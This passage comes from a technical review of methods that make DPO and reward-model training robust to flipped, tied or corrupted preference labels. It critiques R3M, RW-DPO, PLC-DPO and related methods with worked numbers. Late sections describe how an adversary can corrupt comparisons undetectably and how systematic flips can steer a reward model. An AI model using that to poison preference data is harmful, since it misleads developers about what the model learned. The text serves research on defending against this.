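| Myopic | discount 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Myopic | discount 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Irrational | p = 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Irrational | p = 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
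| Irrational | p = 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In 15 of the 27 cases, λ is between 0.1 and 0.4, where R3M flags labels that match the reward model's predictions. The chosen values also don't follow the flip rate. For a perfect learner with 6.25% of labels flipped at random, the best λ for detection would be about 0.94, but the values chosen at this level of irrational noise are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Under myopic noise, the chosen λ is lowest at the mildest level for all three robots, although the best λ for detection rises as corruption falls.

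A low λ may help for reasons unrelated to corruption. It limits the influence of any one comparison, which can steady training on small batches, and it pushes all comparisons towards a similar margin. That would explain how R3M can improve on the ordinary loss even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and none are corrupted. Tuning may also account for some of the gain. Bukharin and colleagues tried nine values of λ in addition to the baseline's settings. For HalfCheetah and Ant, this makes 81 possible combinations for R3M and 9 for the baseline, and the best result from a larger number of attempts tends to look better by chance.

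The R3M experiments also tested the flags directly. At one noise level for each noise model, the share of wrong labels was much higher among comparisons with a positive δ than among those with δ = 0. Any reasonable reward model would produce this difference, because wrong labels have lower fitted margins on average. Under the stochastic noise model, the wrong labels that R3M found were all honest errors, so even a perfect score would not show that the method detects corruption.

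### Language models and real labels

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They added no noise at first, to see whether a robust method would improve training on the original labels.

For DPO, they considered only higher values of the penalty λ: 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for summaries, and 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 for dialogue. The corresponding thresholds run from −0.62 to −1.73, so R3M flags only labels that contradict the model's ranking. Keeping λ above 0.5 makes sense for DPO because training starts from a copy of the reference model, so every fitted margin is exactly zero at first. With λ below 0.5, R3M would begin by flagging the entire dataset.

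The DPO parameter β also affects what a flag means, because it multiplies the change in log-probabilities. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.85, R3M flags a comparison only if training has made the reported winner about 34 million times less likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. If both responses are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), an average change of only about 4% in each token's probability is enough.

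Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, compared each trained model's responses with the reference model's on 800 test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a response counted as the winner only if it won both times.

| | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 11.2% | 57.7% | 9.0% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 11.5% | 62.1% | 11.1% |

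The paper reports win rates and a score based on wins minus losses, which together give the loss rates. R3M raised the win rate by more than four percentage points on both tasks. For summaries, its loss rate also rose by about two points, so its net gain was 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 for dialogue. With 800 prompts, the difference between two independent net scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts, but neither gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

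R3M also beat most of the other methods in the test. The next best method for dialogue was SLiC-HF, which also trains directly on comparisons and had a win rate of 62.3%. For summaries, a simple filtering baseline did slightly better than R3M. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random, R3M stayed ahead of DPO on both tasks, and its lead for summaries grew.

At the end, R3M had flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues infer that both datasets contain noisy preferences and that the summary data may be more prone to them. The flagged shares are weak evidence for either conclusion. If every pair had a true margin of 2.1, honest errors alone would affect 10.9% of comparisons, and a perfect learner would flag all of these errors at any λ in the summary grid. The two tasks also had different grids for λ and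 β, so the difference between the shares may partly reflect different thresholds.

R3M flags only strong contradictions in HH-RLHF, because its threshold for dialogue is −1.10 or lower, so the 1.2% figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, contradicted about a quarter of the labels.

Such a small share of flagged labels can't easily explain the improvement on dialogue. At λ = 0.75 or above, flagging a label reduces its pull by at most 0.25. If R3M flags 1.2% of comparisons, the average pull falls by at most 0.003, compared with an average of 0.5 when DPO training begins. It would be surprising if a change of under 1% raised the win rate by four points. R3M may have flagged more comparisons earlier in training, or the gain may come mostly from tuning and chance. The flags could plausibly matter more for summaries, where R3M flags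 10.8% of comparisons and λ can be as low as 0.65, so the average pull could fall by up to 0.04.

As a final check, Bukharin and colleagues asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the labels on a subset of the training data. It agreed less often with flagged labels than with unflagged ones, which they interpret as a sign that R3M identifies outliers. But agreement would also be lower if the flagged comparisons were close calls. Suppose that Claude chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same true margins as the annotators:

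| Kind of comparison | Chance that Claude agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| Clear, margin 4, correct label | 98% |
| Close call, margin 0.2, correct label | 55% |
| Close call, margin 0.2, honest error | 45% |
| Margin 2, honest error | 12% |
| Margin 2, flipped label that names the worse response | 12% |

A drop in agreement from 98% to around 50% would therefore suggest that R3M had flagged close calls. A drop to well below 50% would show that many flagged labels were wrong, but not why. The last two rows are identical because Claude gets the same two responses in both cases and no information about how the label was produced.

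Claude 3 also judged the responses used to calculate the final win rates. If R3M reduces the influence of labels that Claude disagrees with, the trained model should move towards Claude's preferences, and Claude should favour its responses whether or not those labels were corrupted. Human judges, or a model with different preferences, would provide a more independent test.

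## Nonconvex penalties and a separate category for ties

Under R3M's L1 penalty, grossly wrong labels keep distorting the fit used to detect them. A nonconvex penalty, which levels off once an outlier is large enough, lets the learner ignore such a label or even reverse it. However, training with this penalty may settle on a wrong answer if it starts from a bad fit. Ties are a separate problem because neither possible label is right, and one recent method gives them their own category.

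### Why an L1 penalty leaves part of each outlier in the fit

In ordinary regression, the L1 penalty shrinks every outlier variable by λ, so an error of size λ stays in the fit whether the residual is 5 or 50. Hard thresholding instead sets the outlier variable of a flagged measurement to its whole residual, so the measurement has no further effect. The matching penalty adds the same amount to the objective for every non-zero outlier variable, whatever its size.

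She and Owen show how much this matters on a well-known artificial dataset of 75 observations. Ten are outliers, each shifted by 10, and four others have unusual inputs but sound measurements. The L1 method flagged the four sound observations and none of the ten outliers, and no value of λ made it identify the outliers correctly. Hard thresholding flagged exactly the ten outliers and estimated their shifts at between 9.7 and 10.8.

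Unlike a convex objective, the nonconvex objective behind hard thresholding can have many misleading local minima, so the result can depend on the starting point. She and Owen therefore usually start from a preliminary fit that already resists outliers. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 15 features and 200 outliers at one extreme input, their tuned method missed 0.4% of the outliers and flagged 2.1% of the good observations, while a popular robust method missed 96% of the outliers. But the computation required for the most reliable preliminary fits grows exponentially with the number of features, and She and Owen consider 15 already large, so reward models need a starting point that takes less computation.

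### A loss that ignores extreme contradictions

A loss can also produce this effect without an outlier variable for each label. Statisticians call a loss redescending if a data point's pull falls back to zero as its residual becomes extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, introduce a redescending version of DPO called Hölder-DPO. With their default settings, differentiating the training loss gives a label with fitted margin m a pull of

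6 [σ(m) σ(−m)]².

This is 0.38 at m = 0, 0.07 at m = −2 and 0.0003 at m = −5. After training, the method estimates the flip rate from the fitted probabilities and flags that share of the labels, starting with the lowest fitted margins.

The estimate depends on flipped labels being almost impossible under the true reward. With the default settings, the square of the probability that the true reward gives a flipped label must average close to zero. The square is 0.00004 for the flipped boiling-point label, where the true margin is 5, but 0.20 for a flipped label on the two thank-you notes, where the true margin is 0.2. The assumption therefore rules out frequent flips on close comparisons.

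Fujisawa and colleagues tested detection on continuations of film reviews, after removing pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. With 40% of the labels flipped, the method flagged about 24% of all labels. Of those, 93% were flips, so it found about 55% of the flips. The estimated flip rate depends on γ, which controls how quickly the pull fades. Raising γ from 1 to 8 moved the estimate from 25% to 44%.

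The method estimated that 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels were contaminated. Honest errors alone could account for that share, as the earlier example with a true margin of 1.1 showed. When the researchers read some of the removed comparisons, they often found harmful requests for which both responses supplied information. Some of those pairs may be ties between two bad responses rather than corrupted labels.

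### A reliability weight between 0 and 1

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each label a reliability weight w. The probability of the reported label becomes

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m).

This is the flip-rate likelihood from earlier, with a separate flip probability of 1 − w for each label. At w = 1, the learner trains on the comparison as in ordinary DPO. At w = ½, the label's probability is ½ whatever the margin, so the comparison has no influence. At w = 0, the learner treats the label as reversed.

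A weight below 1 already makes a label's pull fall back toward zero as its fitted margin becomes very negative. With a fixed weight of 0.71, a label with a fitted margin of −5 has a pull of about 0.01, compared with 0.85 in R3M at λ = 0.85.

With one free weight per label, the learner could explain away any label it contradicts. RW-DPO therefore penalizes u = −log w, which is zero for a trusted label and grows as the weight falls. The penalty, known as the minimax-concave penalty, is

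- λu − u²/(2a) if u ≤ aλ
- aλ²/2 if u > aλ.

Its slope is λ at u = 0, which keeps most weights at exactly 1, as an L1 penalty would. The slope then falls steadily to zero at u = aλ, and beyond that point further loss of reliability costs nothing. An L1 penalty on u would make w = 0 infinitely expensive, because −log 0 is infinite. Here a full reversal costs aλ²/2. (This λ is on a different scale from R3M's.)

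### Updating the weights

Training alternates between updating the weights and running weighted DPO. Before each weight update, RW-DPO divides the fitted margins by 1.4826 times their median distance from the median, a measure of spread that equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The result is z. Without this scaling, margins would grow during training, and a fixed λ would flag more and more comparisons. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average margin, so a negative z still means that the learner contradicts the label.

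Let g = tanh(z/2), which runs from −1 for complete contradiction to 1 for complete agreement. The best weight has no simple formula under the full penalty, so the method replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current weight, whose slope is

s = max{λ + log(w)/a, 0}.

The new weight is then

- 1 if g ≥ 0
- min{1, s(1 − g) / [2|g|(1 + s)]} if g < 0 and s > 0
- 0 if g < 0 and s = 0.

Two settings, the cut c and the saturation weight, replace λ and a. The cut is the contradiction at which down-weighting begins, so the first update lowers a weight only if z is below −c. The saturation weight is the value of w at which the penalty becomes flat. These settings give λ = e^c − 1 and a = −log(saturation weight)/λ.

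A cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3 give λ = 1.718 and a = 0.701. In this example, the spread is 2 and a label has a fitted margin of −6.

1. The standardized margin z is −3, so g = tanh(−1.5) = −0.905.
2. The weight starts at 1, so the slope s is 1.718.
3. The new weight is 1.718 × 1.905 / (2 × 0.905 × 2.718) = 0.67.
4. At the next update, the slope is 1.718 + log(0.67)/0.701, or about 1.14, and the weight falls to 0.56.

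As the weight falls, reducing it further adds less penalty. If the margins stay the same, the weight drops below 0.3 at the sixth update and to zero at the seventh. The table compares this label with two milder contradictions.

| Fitted margin | z | Weight after 1 update | After 2 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| −6 | −3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0 |

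With these settings, RW-DPO keeps labels whose z is at least −1 at full weight, down-weights those between −1 and −1.87, and eventually reverses those below −1.87. Other settings allow no reversal. With the cut of 0.85 and saturation weight of 0.005 that Luo and colleagues used for their language model, even the most strongly contradicted label keeps a weight of 0.54.

A drawback of standardizing is that z no longer measures the absolute strength of the evidence. If a dataset had no corruption and its true margins followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly every comparison would be close. A perfect learner using a cut of 0.85 would then flag contradictions of about 0.4 or more. It would flag about 14% of the labels, all of them honest errors.

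### What the theorems assume

Luo and colleagues prove two consistency theorems for a reward that is linear in a fixed number of features. Unlike R3M's theory, these theorems allow the share of flipped labels to stay fixed as the dataset grows. The main assumptions are:

- Every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, so the true weights are 1 or 0.
- The overall scale of the true margins grows faster than log n, where n is the number of comparisons.
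- Few comparisons are close relative to that scale.
- The starting fit points in nearly the right direction, meaning that it gives the features nearly the right relative weights, and this error tends to zero.

The cut must also shrink towards zero as n grows. Then, for any fixed number of training passes, the error in the reward's direction and the average error in the weights both tend to zero (Theorem 2). The share of flips that the method misses and the share of clean comparisons that it flags also tend to zero, and the method fully reverses almost all of the flips (Theorem 3). Neither theorem guarantees exact recovery, which still requires every comparison to clear a detection threshold based on the earlier log n limit.

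Theorem 2 also doesn't show that repeated passes improve the reward. Its bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each pass, although the actual error may well fall.

The assumption of growing margins is the hardest to defend, because collecting more comparisons doesn't make annotators more decisive. The agreement rates discussed earlier imply typical margins of only about 1 to 3. If margins did grow without limit, honest errors would become rare while flips stayed common, which would remove most of the difficulty of telling them apart.

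A good starting fit is more plausible. RW-DPO starts from ordinary DPO, which should find roughly the right direction if labels are flipped at random and the features are symmetric. If the flips depend on the features, that direction can be wrong.

### The conflict over the cut

A smaller cut lets RW-DPO reverse more flips, but it also flags more clean close calls on which the annotator made an honest error. Luo and colleagues give conditions under which RW-DPO can use one cut to reverse every flip without flagging any clean comparison, provided that all the flips are on clear comparisons. The cut must be at most log(1 + q²), where q is the saturation weight. It must also be at least a certain multiple of log n divided by the scale of the margins, plus an allowance for the error of the starting fit.

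These conditions are demanding. With 20,000 comparisons, three features spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and a perfect starting direction, the upper limit on the cut is 0.086. For the lower limit to be below that, the largest possible true margin must be about 690. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far smaller margins, but they don't guarantee that it will work on realistic data.

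Theorems 2 and 3 as stated do not cover any setting in the experiments, because all the cuts are 0.25 or more and the theorems need much smaller ones. A further result covers a cut of 1 with a saturation weight of 0.3, if each round of weight updates runs until the weights settle. No guarantee covers the language-model settings, which only down-weight labels. In those settings, Luo and colleagues expect, at best, an error proportional to the flip rate.

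### Clear-cut flips in simulation

The simulation that flips only comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5 tests whether RW-DPO works where its guarantees don't apply. Luo and colleagues drew the true margins from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 and flipped 5% or 10% of the labels. They chose each method's settings by how well it predicted a separate set of clean labels. One of the alternatives, trimmed logistic regression, drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting comparisons.

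| Method | Detection rate | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| L1 outlier variables | 99% | 34.5% | 19% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

Most of the clean labels that the L1 method flagged must have been correct, because with margins this large only about 13% of clean labels pick the worse response. R3M also flags correct labels when λ is below 0.5. Choosing λ for prediction rather than detection probably made the swamping worse, and a larger λ would have produced fewer false flags.

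RW-DPO flagged far fewer clean labels than there were honest errors, because most honest errors are mild contradictions. But trimming did about as well with a much simpler rule, so the benefit seems to come from strongly reducing the influence of extreme contradictions, not from RW-DPO's particular penalty.

In these runs RW-DPO mostly down-weighted the flips it found. Luo and colleagues also tried the setting from the worked example, which can reverse labels. When they drew the flips from comparisons with a true margin of at least 1.5, it reversed 27% of them. When the minimum margin was 4.5, it reversed 85%. In both cases, at least 98% of the reversed labels were flips. The setting is useful for correcting the clearest mistakes, but it doesn't reverse most flips when they include moderately close comparisons.

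### A clean, a flip and a tie score

RW-DPO has no separate state for ties. Either a weight of ½ or a margin of zero makes the reported label 50/50, so one forced choice isn't enough to tell a random click from a tie.

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, still tries to separate the cases by the fitted margin. It standardizes each margin using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and computes three scores from the result, z:

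- clean score = starting preference for clean + z/τ₁
- flip score = starting preference for flip − z/τ₁
- tie score = starting preference for tie − |z|/τ₂.

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the scores respond to z. PLC-DPO exponentiates the three scores and divides by their sum, which gives shares that add up to 1. It uses these shares to mix three losses:

- the clean loss, −log σ(m), which is the ordinary DPO loss
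- the flip loss, −log σ(−m), which trains on the reversed label
- the tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), which is smallest at m = 0 and so pushes the two rewards together.

Fitted margins mean little at the start of training, so PLC-DPO uses only the ordinary DPO loss for the first 7% of the run. It then phases in the mixed loss, up to 85% of the total. A confidence gate reduces this for comparisons whose shares are nearly equal:

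confidence = [(largest share − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8.

The table uses the paper's main settings, τ₁ = 0.55 and τ₂ = 1.15, after the phase-in. It assumes equal starting preferences, which the paper's list of settings leaves out.

| z | Clean | Flip | Tie | Weight on the mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 70% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 11% | 70% | 18% | 53% |
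| −2 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 84% |

With equal starting preferences, the tie share never exceeds the other two. At z = 0, where the evidence for a tie is strongest, the gate closes and the model trains on the comparison with ordinary DPO. A stronger starting preference for ties would change this, but the method would then treat more clear comparisons as ties.

Subtracting the mean can also cause a problem for labels with small positive margins. Suppose the average fitted margin is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A label with a fitted margin of 0.2 then has z = −0.5. Although the learner's ranking weakly matches this label, the flip share in the example above is 70%, and the reversed label supplies 37% of the loss. RW-DPO would leave the same label at full weight.

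PLC-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO depends heavily on the gradual start. In Cho and colleagues' tests on four sets of prompts, its responses beat ordinary DPO's 59.0% of the time on average, but only 48.9% without the warm-up and the gate. Removing the flip state lowered the figure to 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6%.

### Does the tie score find ties?

Cho and colleagues tested the tie state directly by replacing up to 30% of the training comparisons in UltraFeedback with pairs that had received equal scores, and picking each pair's winner at random. They trained each method on the altered data and compared it with DPO trained on the same data. One of the methods, RE-PO, also corrects labels but has no tie state.

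| Share of ties added | RE-PO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so meaningless labels hurt it less. But its lead over RE-PO grew by only about five points, and those two methods differ in more than the tie state. Training a version of PLC-DPO without that state on the same ties would show more clearly what the state contributes.

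The tie scores barely separated the added ties from other comparisons. Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the dataset with 30% ties. The average tie share was 9.4% on the added ties and 8.4% on the other comparisons. The flip share, which reflects the possibility that a label is reversed, differed more, at 19.4% against 12.7%. PLC-DPO therefore responded to ties mainly by raising the flip share. Raising either share can prevent overconfidence in a random label, but the flip loss also trains the model toward a preference where none exists.

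The results on human judgments are similar. In MultiPref, the average tie share was 8.1% when all the annotators agreed, 9.0% when they disagreed, and 10.0% when "tie" was their most common answer. With 10,461 comparisons, these differences are too large to be chance, but they are very small, and a tie share of 10% is almost no help in telling whether a particular pair is a tie.

### Language models that improve without finding the flips

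Luo and colleagues also compared both methods on a language model, using UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels and training for two epochs (full passes through the data). A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the responses with those from DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two were rated equally good. The last three columns describe RW-DPO's flags.

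| Flip rate | DPO wins | PLC-DPO wins | RW-DPO wins | Detection rate | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | | | |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO missed more than two thirds of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were not flips. Its win rate was still higher than that of DPO trained on the original labels. Its flags were also more precise than random flagging, which would have a precision equal to the flip rate (10%, 20% and 30%).

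PLC-DPO had almost the same win rates without such targeting. Luo and colleagues measured how much weight its loss put on the reversed version of each label. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were flipped, the flipped comparisons received exactly those shares of the weight, as would be expected by chance.

That comparison is a little unfair to PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues calculated its weights from the final model, which had already trained twice on the flipped labels and may have partly learned them. For RW-DPO, they used weights from during training. Cho and colleagues report better separation with 20% of labels flipped, with PLC-DPO giving a flipped label a higher flip share than an unaltered one 73% of the time. But when they flipped only comparisons they call hard, the figure was 59% at a 30% flip rate and 29% at a 5% flip rate, where flipped labels usually got a lower flip share than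 unaltered ones.

A method can improve the policy even if it barely detects which labels are wrong, possibly because random flips mainly weaken the training signal instead of turning it in the wrong direction. Suppose that, without flips, the better response would always win a certain kind of comparison. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the other 70% are still correct, and ordinary DPO fits this best with a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Anything that restores larger margins can therefore help, even if it doesn't identify any flips.

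Results from two simpler methods in the same experiment support this explanation. Both methods treat every label alike and use the true flip rate. cDPO mixes each label with its reverse, which reduces the best margin in the example to 0.32. rDPO corrects for the flips on average, which removes the limit on the margin. At a 30% flip rate, cDPO won 29.9% of the time, DPO 34.5% and rDPO 40.0%. The order was the same at the other flip rates.

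RW-DPO and PLC-DPO go further by reinforcing what the model already prefers. When RW-DPO down-weights a label that contradicts the model's current ranking, that label does less to change the ranking. When PLC-DPO reverses the label, it trains the model to hold that ranking more strongly. With random flips, the model's ranking is right more often than not, so many wrong corrections can do less harm than one might expect. This would also explain why both methods beat DPO on data with no added flips, although the original labels may contain errors too.

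Methods that produced better responses also didn't necessarily predict preferences more accurately. With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO agreed with 61.2% of clean held-out labels, compared with 65.3% for DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate. A method that trains a good policy may therefore be a poor choice for cleaning a dataset or building a reward model.

Using the Skywork reward model as the judge may exaggerate PLC-DPO's gains. Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's flip share predicted where Skywork disagreed with UltraFeedback's labels. Correcting those labels moves the policy towards Skywork's preferences, and Skywork then judges the responses. In tests with a larger model, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 76.9% of 80 prompts when Skywork was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the same responses, the figure was 61.3%, with a standard error of about 5 points.

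## Correct labels that contradict a mistaken model

R3M, Hölder-DPO, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO handle suspect labels differently, but all of them use the fitted margin to identify them. They therefore trust the learner over the label when the two strongly disagree. This works well when the learner's mistakes are small and scattered. If the learner has missed a feature altogether or learned a wrong one, correct labels about that feature get the same margins as gross errors.

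### A few correct labels for short answers

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a long answer and a short one. In 980 of them, the long answer is better by a true margin of 3 because it gives more useful detail. In the other 20, the long answer contains a factual error, and the short, accurate answer is better by 4. No label is corrupted. Annotators make about 46 honest errors on the 980 comparisons and probably none on the 20.

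The long answer therefore wins 934 comparisons and the short one 66. A reward model that can only measure length fits these results best when it scores the longer answer log(934/66), or 2.65, higher. Each of the 20 correct labels then has a fitted margin of −2.65, instead of the +4 a perfect learner would give. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 10%, the probability that one of these labels was flipped is 61% based on the fitted margin, compared with 0.2% based on the true margin.

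R3M with λ = 0.85 would flag all 20 labels. It would also flag the 46 honest errors, which have the same margin. Deleting these 66 labels would leave 934 that all favour the longer answer, so further training would only strengthen the preference for length.

A model that can represent factual errors could do better, but it still has to learn about them from those 20 labels. Until it does, each of those labels has a margin of −2.65, and the ordinary logistic loss gives it a pull of 0.93, compared with 0.07 for a label that favours the longer answer. R3M lowers the pull from 0.93 to 0.85 at λ = 0.85 and to 0.30 at λ = 0.3, and Hölder-DPO lowers it to 0.02. A loss that is better at ignoring gross errors therefore makes its model slower to learn a rare feature that contradicts what it has already learned.

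Longer training doesn't necessarily help. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked fitted margins during DPO training on data with conflicting preferences. The margins of majority preferences rose, while those of minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. The minority labels reflected a different taste rather than a rare fact, but a detector based on margins would have rated them as increasingly likely to be corrupted.

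### Corruption that teaches its own feature

Masking is the opposite problem. Suppose the long answer is better in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. In the other 400, it is only padded and the short answer is better, but careless annotators pick the padded answer in 150 of these. Ignoring honest errors, the long answer wins 750 comparisons and the short one 250, so a learner that only measures length scores the longer answer log 3, or about 1.1, higher.

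| Comparisons | Label | Fitted margin, length only | Fitted margin, length and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Detailed long answer wins (correct) | +1.1 | Large and positive |
| 250 | Short answer beats padded answer (correct) | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| 150 | Padded answer wins (corrupted) | +1.1 | −0.5 |

With the first learner, flagging every negative margin flags all 250 correct labels for short answers and none of the corrupted labels. With the second, the same rule flags all 150 corrupted labels and no others. The flip rate is 15% in both cases. The second learner would also fail if annotators had picked the padded answer in more than 200 of the 400 comparisons, because most labels for that feature would then be corrupted.

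High fitted margins are therefore weak evidence that the labels are good. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied DPO on data with responses from a single pair of language models. Margins and accuracy rose during training without a corresponding improvement in the trained model. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between the two generators that are unrelated to the intended preference.

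### Flips that imitate another reward

Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a minority of flipped labels follow a different reward function and can give RW-DPO the wrong starting direction.

Suppose the true reward depends only on accuracy, while a rival reward also gives a bonus for length. We can plot each comparison as a point, with the difference in accuracy on one axis and the difference in length on the other. The true reward scores both responses equally along one line through the origin, and the rival does so along another. In the wedges between the two lines, the rewards favour different responses. Now suppose we flip every label in the wedges and no others.

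Apart from honest errors, every label now agrees with the rival. If the points are spread evenly in all directions and the two reward directions are 36° apart, the wedges contain 36/180, or 20%, of the comparisons. These data could mean either that the true reward is right and 20% of the labels are flipped, or that the rival is right and none are. Ordinary DPO moves towards the rival when trained on these labels, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near it.

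The sparsity assumption makes this worse, because here the explanation with the fewest flips is the wrong one.

This pattern can arise without a malicious annotator. At an angle of 36°, the rival reward is accuracy plus 0.73 times length, so annotators who all gave length that much weight, and were otherwise perfectly consistent, would produce exactly these labels. Honest errors would leave a faint trace, because labels would look random where the options are tied under the true reward and surprisingly unanimous where they are tied under the rival. To notice this, a learner would need many nearly tied comparisons and a good model of the noise in their labels.

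Luo and colleagues also simulated a milder version, in which flips became more likely as a nuisance feature, unrelated to the true reward, increased. A comparison one standard deviation higher on this feature was about seven times as likely to be flipped. This turned the learned reward in a wrong direction when the features were skewed, but not when they followed a bell curve. The table shows the angle between the learned and true directions in the skewed case, converted from radians.

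| Flip rate | DPO | RW-DPO | Fit to the labels before flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

Averaged over the four flip rates, the error is 0.566 radians for RW-DPO, 0.591 for DPO and 0.153 for the fit to the unflipped labels. The other methods fall between 0.571 and 0.592. RW-DPO has the lowest error of the methods tested, but removes only about 6% of the error that the flips add. If comparisons were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 0.566 would put 18% of them in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the fit to the unflipped labels.

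### How much corruption a ranking can survive

Could a better method recover the true reward from such data? *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) answers a version of this question for ranking under the Bradley-Terry model. The adversary knows the true rewards and can add, delete or change the results for any pair of items. The paper assumes unlimited labels per pair, so the exact win probability of each uncorrupted pair is known.

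The adversary can pick a group of items, pretend that each has a reward higher by the same constant, and change only the results between this group and the rest. Reward differences within the group and among the other items stay the same. The differences around every cycle still sum to zero, so the corrupted results fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly and leave no evidence of tampering.

In their example, judges compare five items on seven pairs. The exponentials of the items' rewards are in the ratio 7:14:14:14:21. The adversary adds log 3.5 (about 1.25) to the rewards of the first two items by altering the three pairs that link them to the others. The ratio becomes 14:28:8:8:12, which moves the first item from last place to second and the second item to the top.

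Agarwal and colleagues prove that the true rewards are identifiable if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, the uncorrupted pairs that cross the split outnumber the corrupted ones. Limiting the corruption of each item separately isn't enough, because if two large clusters share only a few comparisons, an adversary can make the rewards unidentifiable by corrupting most of those few.

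For randomly chosen pairs, the condition limits corruption to one quarter of each item's comparisons. This is because about half of each item's comparisons cross the split when a random graph is divided in half, and corrupting most of these takes just over a quarter of the total. The practical algorithm finds cycles that don't sum to zero and removes comparisons until no such cycles remain. It is guaranteed to tolerate a constant share of corruption per item when each item has many comparisons, but only a shrinking share when comparisons are sparse.

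For a reward model, such a group could be all the long answers. A bias that adds the same amount to each of them changes only the comparisons between long and short answers, and no consistency check would reveal it. Rare features resemble two clusters with few links. In the first example, only 20 comparisons show that accuracy can outweigh length, so 11 wrong labels among them would be enough to teach the model the opposite. The requirements are stricter than in the theorem when each comparison has one binary label.

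### Predicting flips from the comparison

A learner might do better if it knew which comparisons were likely to be corrupted. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a method called FA-DPO that estimates a separate flip probability ε for each comparison:

ε = σ(a weighted sum of features + a constant).

The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO rewards. FA-DPO substitutes ε into the earlier flip-rate likelihood and alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. When ε exceeds ½, FA-DPO trains on the reversed label.

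These features don't depend on which response is labelled the winner, so the model can learn that annotators often err on long responses, but not that they err by favouring the longer one. In the padding example, if every comparison has the same difference in length, the model's length features lead it to assign the same ε to the 150 corrupted labels and the 250 correct labels that favour short answers.

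FA-DPO could also make the rare-feature problem worse. Suppose the 20 short, accurate answers are single sentences, each compared with an unusually long answer. The length difference then identifies those comparisons, and the current model contradicts all of their labels. FA-DPO could assign them a flip probability near 1 and reverse 20 correct labels.

In the theory behind FA-DPO, training recovers the right reward if the flip probabilities are correct, and the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters if the reward is correct. The theory doesn't cover training that starts with both wrong.

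To test FA-DPO on simulated flips, Xu and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. FA-DPO predicted 70.8% of the clean test labels, and the best alternative predicted 54.1%. However, the researchers used a logistic rule on features of this kind to choose which labels to flip, which suits a method that fits a logistic rule. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. They also removed comparisons whose two responses had similar scores, so the test contained few close calls. The results show that a learner can correct even very common flips if it has features that predict them. The methods in the simulation by Luo and colleagues lacked such features.

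### Reward, attention and habit

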